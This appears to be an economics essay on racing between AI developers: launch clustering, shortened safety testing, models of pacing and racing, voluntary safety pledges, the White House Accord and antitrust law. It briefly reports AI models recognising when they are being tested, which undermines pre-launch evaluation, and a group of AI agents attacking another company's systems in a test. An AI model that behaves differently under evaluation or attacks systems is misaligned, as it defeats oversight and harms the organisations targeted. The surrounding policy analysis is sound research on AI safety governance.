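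This is good evidence that developers respond to each other, but it does not fit Qi's model well. In that model, a follower takes its time once a rival has launched, because it can no longer be first. OpenAI instead hurried after its rival launched. That fits a model in which an established firm has income to defend and loses customers to a rival's new product, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's account of joint waiting. It does not show that the two companies had been waiting, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-5.2 was ready before the code red.

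Qi also cites shrinking gaps between launches as a sign of competition. OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 and four more to reach GPT-4. But faster development would also shorten the gaps, even for a developer with no rival. The gaps also depend on which versions an analyst counts.

Elon Musk's SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Musk described it as comparable to Anthropic's Opus models but faster and cheaper. Anthropic had already launched the stronger Fable 5, so SpaceXAI was presenting itself as a cheaper follower. A game-theoretic model that gives a fixed market share to whoever launches first leaves out this role.

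Frequent launches would also weaken the advantage of being first. If developers could launch a new model every two weeks, for example, one that missed a good date could try again two weeks later, so it should lose less by being second with any one model.

### How often chance produces a cluster

Suppose four developers each launch once in every cycle of T days, on dates that have nothing to do with one another. Any of the four can be first. The other three must then each launch within the next w days, which has a probability of w/T for each. The chance that all four fall within w days is therefore

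4 × (w/T)³,

as long as w is no more than half of T.

| Each developer launches once every | All four within 7 days | All four within 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 60 days | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| 30 days | 5.1% | 26% |

If each of the four developers launched once every 90 days, a week containing launches from all four would be surprising. Such a week would occur in nearly half of all years if each launched every 30 days, and in half of all 14-day cycles if each launched every 14 days.

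The 12-day column applies to November 2025. Qi looks back over about three years, or roughly twelve 90-day cycles, and the chance of at least one such cluster in that time is about 11%. That is low enough to be interesting, but it also depends on his having chosen the four developers in advance. If there are eight developers and a cluster of any four would have impressed him, the chance of a seven-day cluster in a single 90-day cycle rises from 0.2% to as much as 10%.

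Counting every launch is better than picking out a memorable fortnight. If three rivals each launch once every 90 days, an average of 0.23 rival launches should fall in the week after any given launch by chance. Over 40 launches, that makes about nine. If the record showed 20, the launch dates would probably be connected.

Launches can cluster for reasons other than strategy. A new generation of chips can let several developers finish training at about the same time. Developers also save announcements for conferences, and three of the November 2025 launches came in the ten days before Thanksgiving. A shared technique can have the same effect. Qi attributes faster launches in 2025 to the entry of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose R1 model, released that January, matched OpenAI's o1 on important benchmarks at much lower cost. But DeepSeek also published its method, so rivals might have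 moved faster because they had learned from it.

Surprises help to separate these causes. If an unexpected leak about one developer's model leads another to change its launch date, chips and conferences are unlikely to be the reason. If a developer postpones a launch because of a technical problem that affects nobody else, a rival that had been hurrying to launch first should slow down.

### Reports of shorter safety testing

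Testing time matches what the models describe more closely than launch dates do, but outsiders know much less about it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) states that the company finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. OpenAI launched the model in March 2023, after about seven months of testing and adjustment.

*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, published in the *Financial Times* in April 2025, reported that OpenAI gave staff and outside groups only days to assess its newest models, down from several months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

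Qi repeats a similar claim from unnamed industry sources that, at the end of 2025, companies released models "without a lot of holding time" and overruled employees who asked for delays. If this is right, competition shortened the time developers had to improve their models, even though they wanted more, as preemption models predict and war-of-attrition models do not.

OpenAI's reply could be right, because automation can fit the same tests into fewer days. The variable that matters in Choi and colleagues' model is β, the chance that testing catches an unsafe model, and the number of days is only a rough guide to it. Other factors have lowered β. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that reliable testing before launch has become harder because models more often recognise when they are being tested. A developer that kept its testing period the same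 could therefore catch fewer dangerous models than before. To judge the *Financial Times* report, one would need a list of the tests OpenAI ran on each model and the problems it found only after launch.

Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI recruited expert forecasters to predict how the timing and publicity of the launch would affect acceleration risk, its term for the danger that a race between developers would lower safety standards and speed up development. According to the GPT-4 system card, they predicted that delaying the launch by another six months would reduce acceleration, as would announcing it more quietly than GPT-3. OpenAI did not delay by another six months. It commented that a quiet announcement could have only a limited effect once people had access to striking new capabilities.

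The forecast is about rivals' speed, which Qi's model holds fixed. There, the follower learns nothing from the leader's launch, so delaying the launch cannot slow the follower's research. The forecasters seem to have expected rivals to learn from GPT-4 or to raise money more easily after its launch. No one can check the forecast, because we can't observe how fast rivals would have moved if GPT-4 had launched at another time.

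### Scientists who fear being second

Biologists who work out the shapes of proteins deposit their results in a public archive, along with standard measures of how well each result fits the experimental data. The first team to publish gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used this archive to test a model much like the one in *Researcher's Dilemma*, in which scientists improve an idea in secret and fear that someone else will publish first.

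"Race to the Bottom", Hill and Stein's study of structural biology, predicts how many citations each protein would attract, using only what a scientist could have known beforehand. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60% more likely than those at the 10th to have two teams racing for them. Teams finished them more than two months sooner, and their work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

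Adjusting for the size of the protein, in case promising proteins are harder to work on, reduced the difference in quality by only 10%. Hill and Stein also compared other scientists with publicly funded consortia, whose task was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. The consortia published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they had less reason to race. They spent slightly longer on promising proteins than on other proteins, while the other scientists spent less time. From the difference between the two groups, Hill and Stein estimate that competition shortened work on the most promising proteins by over four months, or about 20%, and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

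They also ran a survey experiment that asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Those who read that a rival team was probably doing the same work said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who read that they were probably alone. The first group also planned fewer quality checks, but the difference was much smaller, at 3.4% on average and between 5% and 10% for the most substantial checks, such as repeating the main experiment. These are stated intentions, and people may not like to admit that they would skip checks. Still, the result suggests that a developer that cuts its schedule by a third won't necessarily drop a third of its tests.

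When Hill and Stein extended the survey to more than 8,000 researchers, they found the effect on speed in every field. They expect quality to fall wherever there is a large penalty for coming second and quality comes from steady work instead of sudden breakthroughs. Safety testing meets the second condition fairly well. The penalty need not be extreme. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all, although they received less attention. A moderate first-mover advantage in AI could therefore be enough to cause a rush.

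The two fields differ in how they repair rushed work. Later teams recovered about three quarters of the quality lost to racing, but they usually had to start again with a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971. An AI developer can update a rushed model much more cheaply. The update does not undo any harm the model has already caused, so the lower cost of repair is a reason to worry less about unfinished products, but not about unsafe ones.

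### Films, scanners and drive-in cinemas

Film distributors play a timing game every year, mostly without competing on price. In *Seasonality and Competition in Time*, Einav (2002) followed the weekly takings of every film that opened across the United States between 1985 and 1999. The average film earned almost 40% of its total in its first week, so the release date mattered a great deal.

Cinemas are full on holiday weekends partly because people have time to go and partly because distributors save their best films for those weekends. Einav could separate the two effects because films play for several weeks, so he could compare the same film's sales in strong and weak weeks. About half of the seasonal variation in sales came from the films. Underlying demand also peaked roughly a month later than sales. Distributors seemed to choose dates based on past sales, so they crowded into weeks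 when underlying demand was weaker than it appeared.

In *Not All Rivals Look Alike*, a later version of the study, Einav (2010) concluded that total revenue would rise if distributors moved some holiday films by one or two weeks. The holiday clusters do not come from distributors trying to get ahead of each other. AI developers could make the same mistake of clustering their launches if they judged the best week by the attention that earlier launches had received in it.

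The film industry also has data that AI researchers lack, because distributors announce release dates five to six months ahead on average. They often change the date, mostly for strategic reasons and usually by less than a month. *Strategic Microscheduling of Movies* (Dürr, Engelstätter and Ward, 2017) found that distributors were more likely to change a date when films with the same genre, actors or director crowded it, which is direct evidence that they respond to rivals. AI developers rarely publish a date so far ahead, so the same study of AI launches would need their internal schedules.

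Schmidt-Dengler had no record of hospitals changing their plans to buy magnetic resonance scanners, so he used differences between local markets to estimate what each hospital stood to gain and pay. He then calculated when hospitals would have bought scanners under other conditions. From this he concluded that preemption explained only a small part of the effect of competition. An analyst who found that having rivals changes when AI developers launch would still have to show how much of the change came from trying to be first.

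*Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* tests whether firms enter early to deter rivals, using American drive-in cinemas between 1945 and 1957. Everyone could see that small towns had room for few cinemas and large towns had room for many, so an early opening could change how many rivals followed only in mid-sized towns. Early openings were most common in those towns, as expected if owners were trying to deter each other. This motive raised the number of early entrants in mid-sized markets by up to 50% but did not change the number of cinemas in the long run.

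The equivalent test for AI would compare products instead of towns. Developers trying to keep rivals out should launch earliest in markets where it is uncertain how many developers can survive, perhaps tools for a particular profession. They would have less reason to hurry with general chatbots, because several strong competitors will remain in that market whatever any one of them does.

### Timing games in the laboratory

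In an experiment, the researcher knows the payoffs and what each player can see. In *Clock Games*, Brunnermeier and Morgan (2008) had 192 students play a game in groups of six. Each student held an asset whose price rose by 2% every half-second. At a random moment its true value stopped growing, but the price kept rising. Each student learned of this after a separate random delay of up to 45 seconds. The first three to sell received the current price, and the other three received only the lower true value.

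A player who has just learned that the price is too high gains by waiting, because the price is still rising, but risks selling too late. Players could see one another sell in some sessions but not in others. The table gives predicted and observed times in periods.

| | Hidden, predicted | Hidden, observed | Visible, predicted | Visible, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First seller's delay after the warning | 23 | 7.0 | 14 | 6.6 |
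| Gap between first and second sale | 13 | 23.5 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Gap between second and third sale | 13 | 15.5 | 1 | 1.9 |

When players in the experiment could see each other's sales, the second sale came soon after the first. The first sale revealed that the price was already too high, and the remaining players rushed for the two places left. AI launches are also visible, so a first launch could set off others in the same way. But the rush in the experiment depended on the limited number of places. If customers can switch to a better model the following month, a developer that sees a rival launch has less reason to follow within days.

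Players also waited less when they heard the news closer together. When Brunnermeier and Morgan shortened the longest possible lag between players hearing the news from 90 periods to 50, the first seller's average delay fell from 7.0 periods to 4.0. Players have less time to wait when they know their rivals heard the news at about the same time. For AI, this suggests that developers would have less time to improve their models if a new technique reached them all at once than if it spread slowly.

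Most players sold sooner than the theory predicted. Part of this difference is an artefact, because each round ended at the third sale, often before the most patient players had sold. But a later experiment, *Anxiety and Learning in Dynamic and Static Clock Game Experiments*, also found shorter delays than predicted, although the delays got closer to the prediction with practice. Players who watched the game unfold sold sooner than players who had to choose their selling time in advance.

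AI developers have far more at stake than students earning about $15 an hour, and more time to think. They also get less practice, since the students played 45 rounds under the same rules, while every AI launch happens in a different market. If developers are impatient in the way the students were, a model that assumes perfect calculation will predict later launches than actually occur.

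## Slowing a launch race by agreement or promise

Two developers that would both lose from a rush could promise each other to wait. Such a promise helps only if it changes what the rival does. That depends on whether the rival can see the promise, what the developer making it would lose by breaking it, and often whether it still holds if the rival rushes anyway.

### When a promise changes a rival's choice

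In the benchmark example with a leader's share of 0.60, two equal developers rush. The first launches in month 2.6 and each earns 0.214. Suppose developer A makes a binding promise not to launch before month 8.05, the date a lone developer would choose. Developer B can then wait without the risk that A will launch first, so it finishes its model, launches just before A and earns 0.321. A still earns 0.214, so the promise ends the rush without making A worse off, but B gets the whole gain.

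The promise works only if B knows about it, because otherwise B still expects a rush and acts accordingly. The penalty for breaking the promise also has to be at least as large as A's gain from breaking it. Shortly before month 8, A could launch ahead of B and earn 0.321 instead of 0.214, so the penalty has to be at least 0.107. That is a fifth of 0.535, the value of a launch at the lone developer's date. At s = 0.90, the penalty would have to be four fifths of that value.

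A smaller penalty shortens the delay. If A's penalty for breaking the promise is only 0.05, A would gain by breaking it from month 3.8 onwards, so B launches just before then. If both developers instead promise to launch together in month 8.05, each has an expected payoff of 0.267. Launching a day early would add only 0.053, so half the original penalty is enough to deter it.

In Qi's model with three developers, the first launch comes in month 1.04. If one developer promises to wait, the other two still rush against each other, so the date doesn't change. It changes only if two of the three promise.

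A's promise in these examples does not depend on what B does. That is safe in Qi's model, where a follower has no reason to hurry once its rival has launched. It is less safe when developers choose how fast to advance, because one that slows down alone falls further behind every month.

### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and of society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm goes above it, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits arrives at a hazard rate h. (In the full model, h can also rise with the distance above the threshold.)

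When a firm develops at full speed, its profit grows at rate α and its rival's shrinks at rate β. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits still grow when both develop at full speed, at rate α − β.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two sets of strategies. In the racing strategies, both firms always develop at full speed. The pacing strategies depend on the firms' positions:

- If the firms are level at the threshold, both advance at the threshold's speed.
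- If they are level and slightly above it, both pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, both race.
- If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader slows down for it when doing so is profitable.

For an example, let the discount rate be r = 0.06 a year and joint profit growth α − β = 0.04 a year. Safety advances at half of full speed, so g = 0.5. (The paper does not specify a unit of time.) Both firms start at the threshold. If they pace, profits grow at 0.02 a year without danger, and each firm is worth

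1/(0.06 − 0.02) = 25

times its current yearly profit. If they race, profits grow at 0.04 but a disaster may end them, so each firm is worth

1/(0.06 − 0.04 + h) = 1/(0.02 + h).

That is 33 times current profit at a hazard rate of 1% a year, 25 times at 2% and 20 times at 3%. Both firms therefore prefer pacing once the hazard rate exceeds 2% a year.

Below 0.02, pacing cannot last. A firm that races alone from the threshold creates the same danger as two racing firms, and it earns at least as much as it would if its rival raced too. Racing therefore guarantees it at least the payoff from both racing, which is more than 25.

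### Why a shared preference is not enough

Above 0.02, both firms would rather pace, but each must consider what happens if it slows down alone. Suppose α is 0.10 and β is 0.06. A firm that slows alone from full speed to the threshold's speed loses (1 − g)α, or 5 percentage points of profit growth a year. If its rival slows too, the rival takes fewer of its customers, so the firm regains 3 points and its net loss is 2.

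These are the paper's two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α:

| Hazard rate above the threshold | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | Yes | No |
| 2% to 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | No | Yes |

Above 5%, a firm that is ahead prefers to slow down even if its rival never will, because slowing down avoids all danger until the rival catches up. Between 2% and 5%, each firm slows down only if it expects the other to do the same, so the firms may race even though both would be better off if they both slowed down.

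The next table shows why a promise in this middle range has to be conditional. It gives firm B's value at a hazard rate of 3%, as a multiple of current yearly profit.

| What firm A will do | B's value if it paces | B's value if it races |
|---|---|---|
| Always race | 10 | 20 |
| Always pace | 25 | 50 |
| Pace only as long as B does | 25 | 20 |

If A promises to pace no matter what B does, B does best to race, because it can keep taking A's customers. If A promises to pace only as long as B does, B gains no lead by racing and does best to pace. A's threat to race is believable because a firm whose rival is racing does better by racing too. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat can keep both firms pacing throughout the middle range.

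An agreement can come too late to stop a race. In this example, two equally advanced firms that are already above the threshold will pause if they are less than about two and a half years of full-speed work ahead of safety, a gap that safety research would need five years to close. If they are further ahead, they would lose too much by waiting, so they race.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If safety advances at three quarters of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs fall to 1% and 2.5%, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard rate of 3%.

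The agreement that earns the firms the most is not necessarily the safest. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under conditions this example meets, both firms can earn more than 25 in an equilibrium where they take turns developing above the threshold. So a regulator could not assume that firms left to design their own agreement would choose to eliminate the danger.

Both firms in the model also know exactly where the threshold is. Real developers disagree about how safe their systems are, so a firm that sincerely believes it is below the threshold might appear to its rival to be cheating and set off a race.

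### Progress hidden inside the company

The conditional promise works because each firm sees immediately when the other speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's extension with hidden capabilities, a firm deploys a new capability L years after developing it. Until then, the capability is hidden from the rival, earns no profit and creates no danger.

A firm that cheats can therefore race for L years before its rival notices anything. If g is 0.5 and the lag is two years, it gains a lead equal to one year of full-speed work. The rival then starts racing too, but it cannot close the gap because neither firm can exceed full speed. At a hazard rate of 3%, cheating is worth

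50 − 30e^(−0.02L),

measured from the date when the cheat's extra progress first reaches the market. This is 20 with no lag and approaches 50 as the lag grows. It passes 25, the value of pacing, at 9.1 years.

| Hazard rate, per year | Value if both race | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 24.4 | 10 months |
| 2.5% | 22.2 | 4.3 years |
| 3% | 20.0 | 9.1 years |
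| 4% | 16.7 | 23 years |

Secrecy does most damage when the danger only just justifies slowing down. Above 5%, pacing is an equilibrium however long the lag.

The limits seem long because the example assumes profits change slowly. If all its rates were monthly instead of yearly, the limits would be 25 days, 4.3 months, 9.1 months and 23 months. A developer that kept a model internal for half a year could then undermine an agreement that would hold in a slower industry. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, follow their internal research.

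### What one lab's restraint achieves

Gan compares racing with an industry-wide rule. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs put half their computing power into research and finish the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the rule that maximises their joint payoff, the labs put 0.06% of their computing power into research, the period lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. If the rule can lengthen the period by at most 12 months, the chance is 47%.

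The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs are assumed inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 69 months is a result of the model.

Both the contest for the prize and the labs' disregard for each other's losses speed up the race. How much the contest explains depends on which of these forces Gan removes first:

| Share of the gap in catastrophe risk due to the contest | Racing risk 75% | Racing risk 25% |
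|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

The order matters because the forces reinforce each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger responds more strongly to any reward for speed, including the prize. Quoting only the 91% would therefore exaggerate the contest's role. At the lower risk, the contest explains less than half of the gap on average.

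Gan then lets one lab slow down while the other two respond as they like:

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if one lab slows | Risk if all three slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

A lab that almost stops its research achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring. Most of that comes from its own slowdown, since the risk would fall to 61% even if its rivals did not react. Rivals slowing down in response accounts for only the last four percentage points. If the prize were smaller compared with what each lab keeps anyway, rivals would respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

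Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge by all three labs would not hold either, because each would gain by speeding up again. Each lab in Gan's model sets its research share permanently, so the others cannot respond if one cheats. Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion because their firms can respond to a breach. This ability to react lets their two firms restrain each other, though it makes a launch race worse in Fudenberg and Tirole's model.

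In Gan's model, open publication could replace a promise. If every lab published its research findings immediately, no lab could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out. Open publication would also help foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

### Promises with conditions attached

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every other company and country also paused. This has the form of a conditional promise, but it gives a rival little reason to change its plans, because Hassabis named no date or limit and a condition that includes every country is almost impossible to meet. The remark could still help in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm's choice depends on whether it expects others to slow down.

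Anthropic moved from a one-sided promise towards a conditional one. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to hold back models if its safeguards were not good enough for their capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with a policy that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It now promises to delay mainly if it has a significant lead and sees a serious risk of catastrophe. Anthropic argued that pausing while competitors continued would not make the world safer.

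Gan's figures partly support this argument, since one lab's restraint leaves most of the danger in place. A developer also loses least by slowing down alone when it has a large lead. But the revision shows how easily a company can break this kind of promise, because it can rewrite a policy it wrote itself. A rival deciding how fast to move should therefore give such a policy limited weight, especially for the months when keeping it would hurt the company most.

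Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which is its policy on severe risks, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly.

The clause resembles the threat that sustains pacing, but it is a weaker deterrent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival loses customers when the other firm speeds up, whereas a rival that cuts corners may not care much whether OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards. A release by any developer can also trigger the clause, so a single careless company with little to lose could end OpenAI's restraint even if all its main competitors had been careful.

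### The call for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He did so because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems in a test in July 2026. He argued that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

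His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like that of an employee.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The first step is the only one Anthropic committed to taking regardless of what its rivals did. It makes progress more visible but does not limit it. Starting there is sensible, because an agreement on speed would be worth little if nobody could check it. However, Amodei described the evaluators' job as checking safety practices, reporting incidents and assessing alignment, meaning whether models pursue the goals their developers intend. To support a conditional promise about speed, evaluators would also have to tell rivals how fast Anthropic's internal models were advancing.

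Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, noted that the leaders of rival companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Hassabis, all agreed with the proposal within hours. Agreeing required almost nothing of them, since none had yet accepted a limit. Trent, a critic of the proposal, saw it as a moat, a barrier that protects a leading company from competition.

Karpf (2026) similarly pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leader gains from an agreement that freezes everyone's position. But in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategies, a follower races until it catches up, so a leader that slows down gives up its lead. One test of the critics' suspicion is therefore whether a proposed limit would let weaker developers catch up. Amodei's essay suggests that coordinated pacing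 would not, since he wrote that it would not require developers to sacrifice their commercial advantage.

Karpf also questioned Amodei's comparison of the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. According to a summary of the article, Karpf (2026) argued in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervision works only because the government can impose serious penalties. Fudenberg and Koh's model partly answers this objection, because rivals impose the penalty by starting to race when they see a breach. But that penalty also harms the public, and it deters nobody if the danger is too low or the lag too long.

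Amodei (2026) relies partly on another kind of penalty. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* reports that Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in adopting the same practices. If skilled staff really choose employers this way, a developer that breaks its promises will find it harder to hire. However, the essay gives no figures, and this penalty would have to outweigh the value of being first.

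By November, Anthropic had begun working with the evaluators and had taken what Amodei called first steps towards further limits. He now wanted legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, so Anthropic was promising to slow down only within limits it had yet to define.

Giving something up is better evidence of restraint than making a statement. Karpf pointed out that Amodei's concern had not led Anthropic to delay its share sale. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Altman said OpenAI would delay its own sale until it could make safety decisions with confidence. The delay probably cost OpenAI something, but less than it would have cost a company with no other source of money. Basu reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30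 billion from private investors at the time.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control:

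1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole system.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Basu reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

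The Accord contains no promise about speed, so it does little to make one believable. Gan notes that it sets no penalties and does not require the companies to publish audit results, so a rival could learn that a company had an auditor without learning what the auditor found. In Gan's model, the Accord does not change the speed of the race, because each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

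The audits could still make development safer. If they led every lab to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would offset part of the benefit by racing harder, putting all of the remaining 75% of their computing power into research. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4%. The model does not estimate how well the audits would work or how much computing power they would lead labs to devote to safety.

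### The antitrust obstacle

An agreement to slow down faces a legal obstacle that a promise by one company does not. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output almost automatically. For many other forms of cooperation, they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason.

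A safety motive may not be enough to defend a joint slowdown under antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding by its members. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Developers would be making a similar argument if they defended a joint slowdown by saying that racing is unsafe.

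The law also makes conditional promises risky. Two companies can legally each decide to slow down, even if each does so because it expects the other to, but they cannot legally agree to slow down. If one company publicly says it will slow down if its rivals do, and those rivals say they support the idea, the exchange can look like an offer and its acceptance. Stating the conditions more clearly makes the promise more useful to rivals, but it also gives a plaintiff stronger evidence of an agreement.

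*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers alleged in September 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had agreed to slow AI development. The complaint draws on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The alleged harm was to paying subscribers, who would have to wait longer for better models (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

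The statements show that the companies' leaders supported a slowdown, but they don't show that the companies agreed to carry one out. Evidence that the companies had changed their schedules together would be much stronger, but outsiders would find it hard to get because developers keep their planned launch dates private.

### The dispute over an exemption

AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption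 at the same time.

Others argued that the companies did not need an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed a way to structure safety talks until the government takes the lead. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argued that several existing routes allow collective safety work, with different degrees of legal protection and oversight. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), contributors considered whether antitrust law should treat an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. One of the two positions the Chamber offered them was that no exemption is needed because existing principles can identify genuine safety cooperation.

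The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of cooperation. Sharing test methods or warnings about a common flaw resembles the joint research and standard-setting that American authorities already judge under the rule of reason. A limit on how fast each company may improve its products is much closer to a limit on output. Even if existing law permits the first kind, it may not permit the second, which is the kind that slows a race in Gan's model.

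Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs suggest that an exemption allowing firms to talk would be most useful at intermediate hazard rates. In the example, at a hazard rate below 2% a year, two firms would not keep an agreement to pace without outside penalties. Above 5%, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, so the firms may not need to talk. Between 2% and 5%, both are equilibria, and talking could help the firms settle on pacing, which is safer. Real companies might also need an exemption to arrange monitoring or agree on what counts as safe.

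The model leaves out the motive that most worries antitrust authorities, which is that companies could save money by slowing down together. Fudenberg and Koh assume that development costs nothing, but AI companies spend heavily on it. Suppose the hazard rate is 1% a year, so that racing is worth 33 times current profit and pacing is worth 25 times. If racing also costs each firm more than a quarter of its profit, both firms prefer pacing, even though the danger is below the 2% cutoff. A request for permission to slow down is therefore weak evidence that the companies consider the danger high.

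## Slowing a launch race by law

A law can bind every developer at once, so it avoids the trust and antitrust problems that weaken voluntary agreements. But developers launch too early for two reasons, and many laws address only one. The first is the race between developers. The second is harm that falls on other people, which can lead even a developer with no rival to launch too soon.

Qi's benchmark example assumes that launching a model of quality q does harm of (1 − q)², where 1 is the value of a perfect model launched today. With a leader's share of 0.60, the race leads to a first launch in month 2.6, while a lone developer would wait until month 8.05. A planner who also counted the harm would have both developers launch in month 10. The first launch is therefore 7.4 months too early by the planner's standard. The race accounts for 5.4 of those months, and the developers' disregard for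 the harm accounts for the other two. That disregard would account for more months if the model were more dangerous.

### Minimum standards

A minimum standard bans developers from launching a model until it reaches a set quality. In the example, quality depends only on time, so for two equal developers the standard amounts to an earliest launch date.

| Earliest launch allowed | Launches (month) | Quality at launch | Total harm, discounted |
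|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 2.6 and 8.05 | 0.41 and 0.80 | 0.34 |
| Month 3 | 3 and 8.05 | 0.45 and 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Month 3.7 | Both in 3.7 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Month 5 | Both in 5 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Month 8.05 | Both in 8.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Month 10 | Both in 10 | 0.86 | 0.02 |

If the law allows launches before about month 3.6, one developer launches as soon as it is allowed to, and the other finishes its model first. If the earliest legal date is later than that, both launch on that date, because launching together is then worth more than launching second.

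A slightly stricter standard can therefore increase total harm. Moving the earliest allowed launch date from month 3 to month 3.7 improves the first model a little, but the second developer then launches at a quality of 0.52 instead of 0.80, and total harm is higher than with no standard. The earliest date must be later than about month 4 to reduce harm below the level with no standard. It must be later than about month 4.9 to reduce harm below the level under a standard set just short of the point where the second developer switches to the lower-quality launch.

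Qi concludes that any standard between the racing date and the planner's date improves welfare. He misses this problem because he assumes both developers launch at the racing date when there is no law. His main result still holds. After month 8.05 a developer gains nothing by waiting, so a standard set at month 10 makes both launch then, which corrects for both the race and the unpaid harm.

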